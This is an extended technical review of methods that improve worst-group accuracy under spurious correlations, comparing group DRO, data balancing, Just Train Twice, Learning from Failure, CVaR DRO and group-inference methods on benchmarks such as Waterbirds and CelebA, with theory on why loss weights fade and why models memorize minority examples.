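| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 74 |
| Class upsampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 19 |
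| Group upsampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 39 |

Group subsampling is 1.7 points behind group DRO on average, and the whole gap comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets group subsampling averages 82.2%, against 81.3% for both group DRO and group upsampling. It also takes about an eighth of the time per epoch.

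Differences of two or three points on a single dataset mean little here. The three classes of MultiNLI are almost equally large, so class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs and should perform like ERM, but it scored 2.7 points lower.

The ERM baseline is 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than it was in the 2019 group DRO experiments, probably because the search over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties was wider. Compared with this extensively tuned ERM model, training with group labels adds at most 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA.

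MultiNLI is the clear exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too crude for such a mild shortcut. So few pairs contain a negation word that a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing sacrifices much of the training data to remove a correlation that matters little for most of it. Group subsampling leaves 9,126 pairs. Group upsampling did best when it stopped after two passes, by which time it would have shown the network only about 64% of the largest group. Group DRO bases its weights on each group's loss, so it shifts them only as far as needed. The explanation is plausible, but the only direct support that Idrissi and colleagues offer is one hand-picked sentence pair.

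### Why the weights wear off

Upsampling depends on regularization much more than subsampling does. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group upsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for group subsampling. ERM lost 9.4 points as well, so part of the drop comes from restricting the tuning of a model trained on all the data.

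Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that loss weights lose their effect over long training. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, weighting the loss on one class up to 256 times as heavily as the loss on the other. The weights strongly affected how often the network predicted "dog" early in training, but no longer did after 1,000 epochs. Networks trained with different loss weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

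The cause is easiest to see in a linear classifier that already gets every training example right. Let s be the length of its parameter vector and d an example's distance from the decision boundary. When s·d is large, the usual logistic loss is close to exp(−s·d). Multiplying that loss by a weight c gives

c · exp(−s·d) = exp(−s · (d − ln c / s))

so the weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln c / s. But once the data are separated, training can always lower the loss further by making s larger, and s keeps growing. A weight of 256 is worth a shift of 0.55 when s is 10 and 0.0055 when s is 1,000.

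As s grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the total loss, whatever their weights, so the boundary moves toward the position where its nearest examples are as far away as possible. This is the maximum-margin classifier, and the examples that fix its position are called support vectors. Positive weights don't change this classifier, but discarding examples can, because it may remove support vectors. By the zero-loss argument, ERM and group DRO can share the same optimal solutions, and training approaches the one with the maximum margin.

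It also explains which kinds of regularization help. An ℓ₂ penalty limits s and so keeps ln c / s from vanishing. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit s, restored none. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, also restored some of the effect, but they could not explain why.

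The underlying proof covers linear models. Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training, as long as each weight converges to a positive value. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account for deep networks and for learned weights. However, in Byrd and Lipton's experiment, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to disappear. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so weights still matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

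### How a model memorizes the minority

The margin argument doesn't explain why the maximum-margin classifier should favor the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) address this with a toy model in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Each input has a core feature centered on the label (+1 or −1), a spurious feature centered on the spurious attribute, and many noise features unrelated to either. The spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature.

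With enough noise features, every training example has a nearly unique noise pattern. A linear classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on that pattern, which gets the example right without affecting the classifier's answer on any other. Each memorized example makes the parameter vector longer. The maximum-margin classifier separates the data with the shortest parameter vector, so it tends to memorize as few examples as possible.

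Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 950 in the majority groups and 50 in the minority groups, and that the core feature predicts the wrong label for 16% of them, as it does when its standard deviation is 1. A classifier built on the spurious feature has to memorize the 50 minority examples, while one built on the core feature has to memorize about 160 examples across all groups. Training produces the spurious-feature classifier because it requires less memorization. New minority examples have new noise patterns, so this classifier gets nearly all of them wrong, while the core-feature classifier would be right about 84% of the time in every group.

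Upweighting the minority does not change these counts, but subsampling does. With 50 majority and 50 minority examples left, a model that relies on the shortcut must still memorize 50 examples, but one that relies on the core feature now has to memorize only about 16.

In the general version, the squared length of the best shortcut classifier grows at most in proportion to the number of minority examples, and that of any core-feature classifier grows at least in proportion to the total number of examples. Sagawa and colleagues use this to prove that with enough noise features the worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a model without noise features can keep it below a quarter. The proof assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one. Waterbirds has 19, so the theorem does not apply to the benchmarks, and the argument there depends on experiments.

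When minority groups in CelebA were upweighted, the narrowest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data fell below 40%. When the groups were subsampled instead, wider networks did better. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9%, with about the same average accuracy as the narrow network trained on all the data. In simulations, increasing model size also stopped hurting worst-group accuracy when the groups were equally large or when the spurious feature carried no information.

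Idrissi and colleagues built a variant in which the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly, but the spurious feature has four times the scale and is quicker to learn. ERM still relied on the spurious feature and memorized the examples that didn't fit it. The model learned to use the core feature with group subsampling, but with group upsampling it did so only when training was carefully stopped early.

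*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss of regression models trained with ERM, as long as the test data resemble the training data.

### Why discarding data can help without memorization

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a second explanation, based on the tails of the data. In a simple case with one feature, one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, and each class is spread around its center in a bell curve. The maximum-margin threshold lies halfway between the most extreme example of each class on the side facing the other. The most extreme of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.9 standard deviations from the center, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.5. This difference moves the threshold about 0.7 standard deviations toward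 the smaller class, whose errors rise. Discarding 9,900 examples from the larger class puts the threshold back in the middle.

The effect disappears if the data have no tails. When each class is spread evenly over a fixed interval, 100 examples already come close to the edge, and another 9,900 cannot go past it. Subsampling then does not help and can do slightly worse.

When groups rather than classes are imbalanced, the same asymmetry tilts the boundary and makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this for groups with bell-shaped tails when the majority's extra reach exceeds the distance between the centers of the two attribute values. Their abstract uses the term "heavy tails", but their theorems compare bounded distributions with bell-shaped ones, which statisticians usually call light-tailed.

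To test the idea on real images, they took a fine-tuned ResNet50 and refitted only its last layer on group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. When they compressed the network's 2,048 features to four, the results were nearly the same, rising from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear classifier on four features has very little capacity to memorize individual images, so memorization in the last layer probably doesn't fully explain why subsampling helps. The evidence for the tails themselves is weaker, consisting mainly of histograms in which the groups do not look evenly spread.

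### When class balancing backfires

Subsampling by class can discard the very examples a model needs. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared ways of balancing classes on BERT and ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, training both until the training loss was close to zero.

On Waterbirds, class subsampling cuts the number of landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113. Only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain, and their share of the training data falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. Worst-group accuracy also fell. On CelebA, the small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 stay and their share rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Class subsampling was the best class-balancing method on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

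Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class subsampling altogether, but the CelebA result suggests that this advice was too broad. They suspected that randomly discarding examples left too few from the worst group. That could happen on Waterbirds, but their largest drop was on CivilComments, and nobody seems to have explained it. Too few worst-group examples seems an unlikely cause there, because class subsampling keeps every toxic comment and roughly 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity.

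Class upsampling and class upweighting failed in a different way. On CelebA and CivilComments, which have the most unequal classes, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting the minority group within the smaller class. In CelebA, class upsampling draws each blond man 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person, and over a long run the network memorizes the images of blond men. The margin argument predicts a similar result, because the effect of the weights fades with training and leaves the ERM solution. The experiments do not separate the two causes. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which would explain why class upsampling did well in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, who used group labels to choose when to stop training.

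LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding examples from the larger class until the imbalance is moderate, then upsampling the smaller class. On Waterbirds, this reached 81.1% with two landbirds for every waterbird, against 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a ratio of three to one was best, at 77.6%. On CelebA, the method reduced the collapse but did not beat plain subsampling.

Their results also limit the 2020 finding that larger models do worse, which came from experiments with small networks and random features. With pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters and a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among those that fitted all the training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, larger models did no better or did worse.

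Balancing the groups also assumes that the correlation it removes is misleading. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines a related scheme from the fairness literature, which weights the data so that group membership and outcome become independent. In models too simple to fit every example, the effect of these weights lasts through training. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, they pull each group's predictions toward the overall rate of positive outcomes. A large group's rate is already close to the overall rate, so a small group's predictions shift more. The predicted log-odds of a group with a higher true rate fell by 0.26 when it was the minority and by 0.07 when it was the majority, and the model missed more of the minority's positive cases. Balancing away a real difference between groups therefore causes errors if the difference persists after deployment.

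### Adding examples instead of discarding them

Upsampling repeats the same few minority images, and subsampling discards most of the majority images. A third option is to create new images, which *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) does with an image generator and without group labels.

They first sort the training images of each class into clusters, using features from the pretrained model CLIP. They then fine-tune the generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that name the class and contain a learned code for the cluster. Before generating images, they merge near-duplicate clusters, whose shared content would otherwise come up too often. They generate as many images as the training set already has, choosing clusters in inverse proportion to their size, and train an ERM classifier on the real and generated images. Finally, they refit the classifier's last layer on a second generated set with an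 equal number of images from each merged cluster.

The full procedure reached worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs photographed with different furniture and objects. The extra training images account for less than half of the improvement. Without the last step, they raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds, from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA and from 64.2% to 70.3% on MetaShift. Adding the same number of images generated from prompts containing only the class name lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 70.5% and barely changed it on CelebA.

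Most of the gain on the first two datasets comes from refitting the last layer. When Luo and colleagues took a classifier trained only on the original images and refitted its last layer on the generated balanced set, it reached up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. The result is sensitive to the size of that set. On Waterbirds it was 84.1% with 8 images per cluster, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16, and a developer without group labels has no obvious way to choose the best size.

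Generated images cannot add much information about a group with few training images. In two of the Waterbirds clusters where bird and background conflict, the generator had 25 real images per cluster to learn from. The most accurate generative method in the comparison, which also relies on a segmentation model and prior group information, reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA. Group subsampling, which needs group labels but no generator, reached 89.1% and 85.6% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, almost the same as SAGE. The comparison is approximate because the two studies tuned their models differently, but on Waterbirds, training on 224 real photographs balanced across groups worked about as well as using thousands of generated ones.

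## Can a model's own mistakes point to the minority groups?

Group DRO and group balancing need a group label for every training example. Several methods from 2020 and 2021 instead guess which examples belong to minority groups. They train one model, find the training examples it handles badly, and give those examples more weight when training another model. The guess is useful only if the first model's mistakes fall mainly on the minority groups, which depends on what a network learns first.

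### Why early mistakes are informative

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a network to name handwritten digits, colored so that color and digit matched in 99% of the training images. On test images where color and digit were unrelated, it got 50.3% right, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. They then trained a network to name the color, with the digit as the misleading cue, and it scored 99.97%, against 100% with unbiased data. The correlation was the same in both tasks, but it greatly reduced accuracy only when the misleading cue was easier to learn than the right one.

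In the harmful case, the loss on majority examples quickly dropped to near zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and started to fall only after the model had fitted the majority examples. In the harmless case, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for this pattern in a simplified model of two-class training. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α the majority groups' share of the data. If

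β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

then there is a period early in training when the loss is below log 2 on every majority example and above log 2 on every minority example. A two-class model has a loss of log 2 when it gives each class a probability of one half, so during that period the model's errors are exactly the minority examples. With α = 0.95, as on Waterbirds, the shortcut only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. With α = 0.6 it would have to be five times as strong. The theorem covers very wide networks and describes an average over random starting weights.

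Fazla and Hashemi tracked how a ResNet50 responded to Waterbirds images of landbirds on land, showing it the whole image, only the bird, and only the background. Its response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

Learning the shortcut also slows learning of the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows that, in a simple network that has learned the shortcut, the gradient toward the core feature shrinks to 4α(1 − α) of its normal size, or 19% at α = 0.95. The majority examples already have a low loss by then, so they contribute little to the gradient, and the minority examples are too few to make up for them.

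### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, turns this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Train an "identification model" with ERM for T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the error set, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each error-set example and one copy of every other example.
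4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

If T is too large, the identification model fits every training example, so the error set is empty. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on both text datasets. Sixty epochs is still early for Waterbirds because the dataset is small, full training ran for up to 300 epochs, and the identification model had a low learning rate and a strong ℓ₂ penalty.

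The table shows worst-group test accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure also upweight hard examples without using group labels for the training data.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6; 97.3 | 75.9; 96.0 | 78.0; 91.2 | 86.7; 93.3 | 91.4; 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2; 95.6 | 64.4; 82.5 | 77.2; 85.1 | 81.1; 88.0 | 88.9; 92.9 |
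| MultiNLI | 67.9; 82.4 | 68.0; 82.0 | 70.2; 80.8 | 72.6; 78.6 | 77.7; 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4; 92.6 | 60.5; 92.5 | 58.8; 92.5 | 69.3; 91.1 | 69.9; 88.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, while lowering average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points. But Liu and colleagues tuned every method on group-labeled validation data, and JTT's advantage disappears when they tune it for average accuracy instead. Idrissi and colleagues tuned the ERM baseline more thoroughly and found that JTT improved on it by less than one point on average.

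### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues compared the error sets with the true group labels, which JTT never uses in training. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but only 19.1% of the set was from that group. That works out to 49 of the 56 images, in a set of about 257. The other rows below are calculated from the share of each group that Liu and colleagues found in the error set. The last column gives the mix of groups the second model would be trained on with λ = 100.

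| Group | Share of training data | Images in error set | Share of error set | Share of second training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | about 4 | 1% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | about 69 | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | about 49 | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | about 136 | 53% | 48% |

More than half of the error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the smaller class and a briefly trained model leans toward answering "landbird". These images are still useful, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them all from the error set.

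"Just Train Twice" (JTT) also tests upweighting only the true minority groups, using the real group labels. This reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. The true minority groups did worse than JTT's noisy error set because upweighting them left the classes unbalanced. On Waterbirds it may even have worsened the imbalance, since landbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by more than three to one.

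So JTT corrects class imbalance as well as the shortcut, and on some datasets it does little beyond correcting the imbalance. By the same arithmetic, about 85% of the CelebA error set is blond people, mostly women. Non-blond women, who also go against the correlation, are about a hundredth as common in the error set as in the training data. On CivilComments, the toxic groups are all about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and the non-toxic groups are less than a tenth as common. Toxic comments are 11% of the training data, so they must make up well over 90% of the error set. JTT is then nearly the same as upsampling the toxic class, which would explain why the two methods scored almost the same on this dataset in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

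MultiNLI has the least informative error set. The set contains roughly 61,000 sentence pairs, almost 30% of the training data, and only 2.2% of them belong to the worst group. JTT's gain was also smallest on MultiNLI.

The choice of individual examples matters much less than the mix of groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced each member of the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy dropped by 0.7 points, to 86.0%. Replacing the majority-group members with random majority images, regardless of class, lowered it much more. Three quarters of majority images are landbirds on land, so this swap removes most of the extra waterbirds.

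### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure (LfF), predates JTT and trains two networks side by side. The first is biased on purpose. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy

GCE(p, y) = (1 − p_y^q) / q

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. The gradient of GCE is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p_y = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient and one with p_y = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The biased network therefore concentrates on examples that it already gets right, which are mostly those where the shortcut works.

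The second network trains on ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

W(x) = CE(biased) / [CE(biased) + CE(second)]

For example, a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0 under the biased network and 0.5 under the second gets a weight of 0.8. A landbird on land with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2.

LfF needs the deliberate bias in its first network. On the colored digits, LfF reached 74.0% accuracy on unbiased test images, compared with 50.3% for ERM. When the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM. A network trained normally eventually learns part of the real task, and its loss then no longer identifies the minority examples. JTT avoids this by stopping the first network's training early.

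Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on the same actions elsewhere. LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. But Liu and colleagues found that LfF did worse than JTT on all four datasets they compared, and they suspect that updating both models at once makes training unstable. On CivilComments they tuned q to 0.00001, which practically turns the bias off, and LfF gained 1.4 points over ERM.

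Fazla and Hashemi also train a deliberately biased network first, but they use it to choose training data. They argue that a single loss score mostly reflects the background, so a common bird in an unusual place looks hard and a strange bird in its usual place looks easy. They score the bird and the background separately, with one network for each, and use the scores to select a small training set. Plain ERM trained on a tenth of Waterbirds, selected this way, had worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than standard ERM.

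### CVaR DRO and the moving target

CVaR DRO (distributionally robust optimization of the conditional value at risk) does not use a first model at all. It minimizes the worst loss over every possible subset that makes up a fraction α of the training data (α is now a setting, no longer the majority share):

max_q Σ qᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the weights qᵢ sum to one and none exceeds 1/(αn)

The maximum puts all the weight on the α·n examples with the highest loss. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the maximum is an upper bound on the worst-group loss, whatever the groups are. For convex losses, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced algorithms whose number of gradient computations does not grow with the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues adapted the paper's code.

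Setting α was hard. The smallest group in Waterbirds would require α of about 0.012, but Liu and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The best was 0.2, which gives 959 images five times their usual weight and the rest none. The two minority groups together have only 240 images, so at least 719 of the 959 must come from the majority groups.

The images CVaR selects also keep changing. Waterbirds on land made up a steady 19% of JTT's error set, but their share of the CVaR set varied between 1% and 10%, and at times that set included as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land. On CelebA, where the best α matched the size of the smallest group, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the CVaR set than of JTT's error set, but the CVaR set contained only 13% of all blond men, compared with 95% for JTT.

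Liu and colleagues tested whether the changing selection was the problem by recomputing JTT's error set every K epochs from the second model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with K = 10, 72.1% with K = 20, 86.8% with K = 30 and 88.6% with K = 50. Standard JTT, which never updates the set, reached 86.7%. Frequent updates lowered accuracy, while occasional ones did no harm and may have helped, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call a fixed set critical.

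They leave the reason open, but a plausible one is that the method removes the errors it relies on. Once the model has learned the upweighted waterbirds on land, their loss falls and they drop out of the set, replaced by examples that are hard for other reasons. The model can then drift back to the shortcut until it misclassifies waterbirds on land again. A briefly trained model's mistakes are informative because that model relies on the shortcut, so they stop being informative once the model is partly corrected.

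### Choosing pairs instead of weights

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first model's predictions to change the second network's internal representations. It does this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place its representations of some pairs of inputs close together and those of other pairs far apart.

After training a regularized ERM model, they pick a random training image as the "anchor". Its positives are images with the same label but a different first-model prediction, and its negatives are images with a different label but the same prediction. Take a waterbird on water that the first model called a waterbird. Its positives are waterbirds that the model mistook for landbirds, probably because they were on land. Its negatives are landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, probably because they were on water. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are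 the representations of the anchor, a positive and a negative, scaled to length one, the loss for each positive is

−log { exp(z·z⁺/τ) / [Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)] }

where the sums run over all positives and all negatives and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. The loss falls when the two waterbirds move together despite their backgrounds and when the anchor moves away from the landbirds that share its background. Training minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and ordinary cross-entropy.

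Correct-N-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. In the same experiments, JTT reached 83.8% and 81.5%, and group DRO reached 89.9% and 88.9%. On CivilComments, Correct-N-Contrast scored 68.9% against JTT's 69.3%, and its average accuracy was more than nine points lower.

The gain comes from how the pairs are selected. When positives and negatives were chosen by label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as ERM's 62.6%. The method also works with an imperfect first model, whose output correctly identified the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of CelebA images.

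But large errors in that first stage lower worst-group accuracy. On colored digits, Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the true colors with random ones. When they replaced a quarter, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% for Correct-N-Contrast and from 78.4% to 43.6% for JTT.

### Where the premise fails

A mislabeled example also counts as a mistake by the first model, so a method that upweights mistakes will teach the wrong label. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, randomly flipped some of the training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on Waterbirds and then on CelebA. END is their method.

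| Method | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7; 48.7 | 64.8; 47.7 | 64.9; 48.0 | 62.9; 48.5 |
| JTT | 84.6; 82.2 | 56.5; 74.8 | 6.0; 24.5 | 2.7; 15.1 |
| LfF | 71.0; 78.8 | 71.0; 8.0 | 72.6; 2.7 | 66.0; 5.2 |
| END | 82.8; 82.6 | 84.2; 79.7 | 83.2; 81.1 | 81.8; 77.8 |

Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels creates about 480 mislabeled images, twice the number of minority images. JTT repeats the error set up to a hundred times in its second training run, so wrong labels can outnumber right ones. At 20% noise, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far below chance, so the network had learned something close to the reverse of the task.

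END (entropy-based debiasing) selects examples by the first model's uncertainty instead of its errors. A landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird has a high loss, but the model is confident in its prediction. A waterbird on land gives the model conflicting evidence, so its prediction is more likely to be uncertain. This works only if the first model neither memorizes the wrong labels nor becomes overconfident, so Oh and colleagues train it with a noise-tolerant loss and a penalty on confident answers, and average the predictions of many snapshots of the network. On Waterbirds, END is slightly behind JTT with clean labels but ahead when Oh and colleagues add artificial label noise.

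Filtering out mislabeled examples beforehand is risky. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) found that such filters also discard valuable minority examples, because both kinds are hard to learn. It recommends emphasizing the minority first and filtering afterwards. Another way to separate minority examples from mislabeled ones is to use a small trusted set with group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to weight training examples, and almost all mislabeled minority examples received weights near zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the labels corrupted.

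The premise also needs a clear difference in difficulty between the shortcut and the core feature. If the core feature is much easier, as when Nam and colleagues trained a network to name colors, the shortcut does no harm. If the two are close in difficulty, the premise may not hold, but the shortcut can still do harm. Qiu and colleagues built artificial data in which both features are functions of a string of +1s and −1s, so that they could set the complexity of each. They found that a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature still slows down the learning of the core feature.

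When the shortcut was a product of 4 inputs and the core feature a product of 10, the network learned the shortcut first, and JTT's error set matched the minority well. In a second design, which built each feature from terms of increasing length, the network learned parts of both features at once. There, the overlap between the error set and the true minority (the size of their intersection divided by that of their union) never reached 0.5, and upsampling the error set did not improve worst-group accuracy. A harder set of composite images gave the same result.

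The lack of improvement is stronger evidence than the overlap score. JTT works on Waterbirds even though, by the estimates above, its error set there has an overlap of only about 0.3 with the two minority groups. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are, because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

Even when there is a good epoch at which to stop training the first model, a developer has to find it. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the stopping epoch T from 20 to 100. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and dropped on either side. On CelebA, the best value was a single epoch, so a good setting for one dataset is little help in choosing one for another.

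### A signal after convergence

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a test that blurs each training image and flags it if the model's predicted class changes. The test uses a fully trained ERM model, so it doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch. The loss is near zero on every group by the end of training, but Kumar assumes that the network has memorized the minority examples, and that memorized answers are more fragile than answers based on a shared rule.

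On Waterbirds, this flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but it also flagged 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged images, 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images, sampled the four resulting pseudo-groups equally often, and retrained. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true group labels.

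The remaining gap arises because most flagged landbirds are actually on land, so landbirds on water make up only about 9% of the rebalanced training data, instead of the 25% they would get with true labels. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels. Waterbirds on land went from 1% of the data to about 13% and account for most of the improvement.

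The evidence so far is limited to one dataset, one training run per method and one blur size, with no comparison against published methods. The ERM baseline is also weak, and the tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues beats even Kumar's final model.

Memorization may not be the right explanation either. Blurring removes fine detail, including much of what distinguishes one bird from another, but keeps the broad colors of forest and water. A network that relies on the background when the bird is too blurred to recognize would change its prediction on exactly the minority images, whether or not it had memorized them. If that is the reason, the test should fail for shortcuts that are fine details, such as the metal tokens in hospital X-rays, because the blur would erase the shortcut too.

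## Can an algorithm find the groups when nobody has labeled them?

Just Train Twice collects the training examples that a first model got wrong and treats them all alike. Other methods use an algorithm instead of an annotator to assign every training example to a pseudo-group, then run group DRO or group balancing on the pseudo-groups. If the pseudo-groups matched the real groups, a developer would get the accuracy of group DRO without paying for group labels. Whether they match depends on what the algorithm uses to tell groups apart.

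### Clusters and violated invariance

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an ERM model and clusters its features for the training examples separately within each class, in the hope that, for instance, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land end up in different clusters. It then trains a second model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. According to Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, GEORGE keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the worst validation cluster, so it uses no group labels at any stage.

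One table lists GEORGE's published worst-group accuracy as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM and 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO with true labels. GEORGE assumes that the spurious attribute is one of the main differences between examples of the same class. Photographs of blond people differ in pose, lighting and age as well as gender, and nothing makes a clustering algorithm split them by gender, which may be why the gain on CelebA is so small. The method does better when the rare group looks distinctive. On a test that separates the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 95% of the eights removed from training, GEORGE reached 95.7% against 93.9% for ERM.

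Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), searches for a split of the training data on which a given model behaves inconsistently. It builds on invariant risk minimization (IRM), which assumes that the training data come from different environments, such as hospitals, where the spurious correlations differ in strength. IRM looks for a single model that is optimal in every environment. To test this, it multiplies the model's output f(x) by a number w and checks whether moving w away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment. If so, the model is over- or underconfident there, and IRM penalizes this by adding the squared gradient of that environment's loss with respect to w to the training loss.

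EIIL turns the test around. It fixes a reference model, normally an ERM model, and looks for the environments that make the penalty as large as possible:

max_q Σ_e [ ∂/∂w (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w·f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]², evaluated at w = 1

Here qᵢ(e) is the share of example i that belongs to environment e in a soft split, and each example's shares add up to one.

With two classes and two environments, the best split can be worked out by hand. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and let m = y·f(x), which is positive when the reference model is right. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−w·m)), the gradient at w = 1 is −m / (1 + exp(m)). A confident correct answer with m = 3 contributes −0.14, and a confident mistake with m = −3 contributes +2.86. Correct answers contribute negative numbers and mistakes positive ones, so they cancel if they share an environment. The penalty is therefore largest when one environment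 holds all the reference model's mistakes and the other holds all its correct answers. EIIL passes this split on to group DRO or an invariant learning method.

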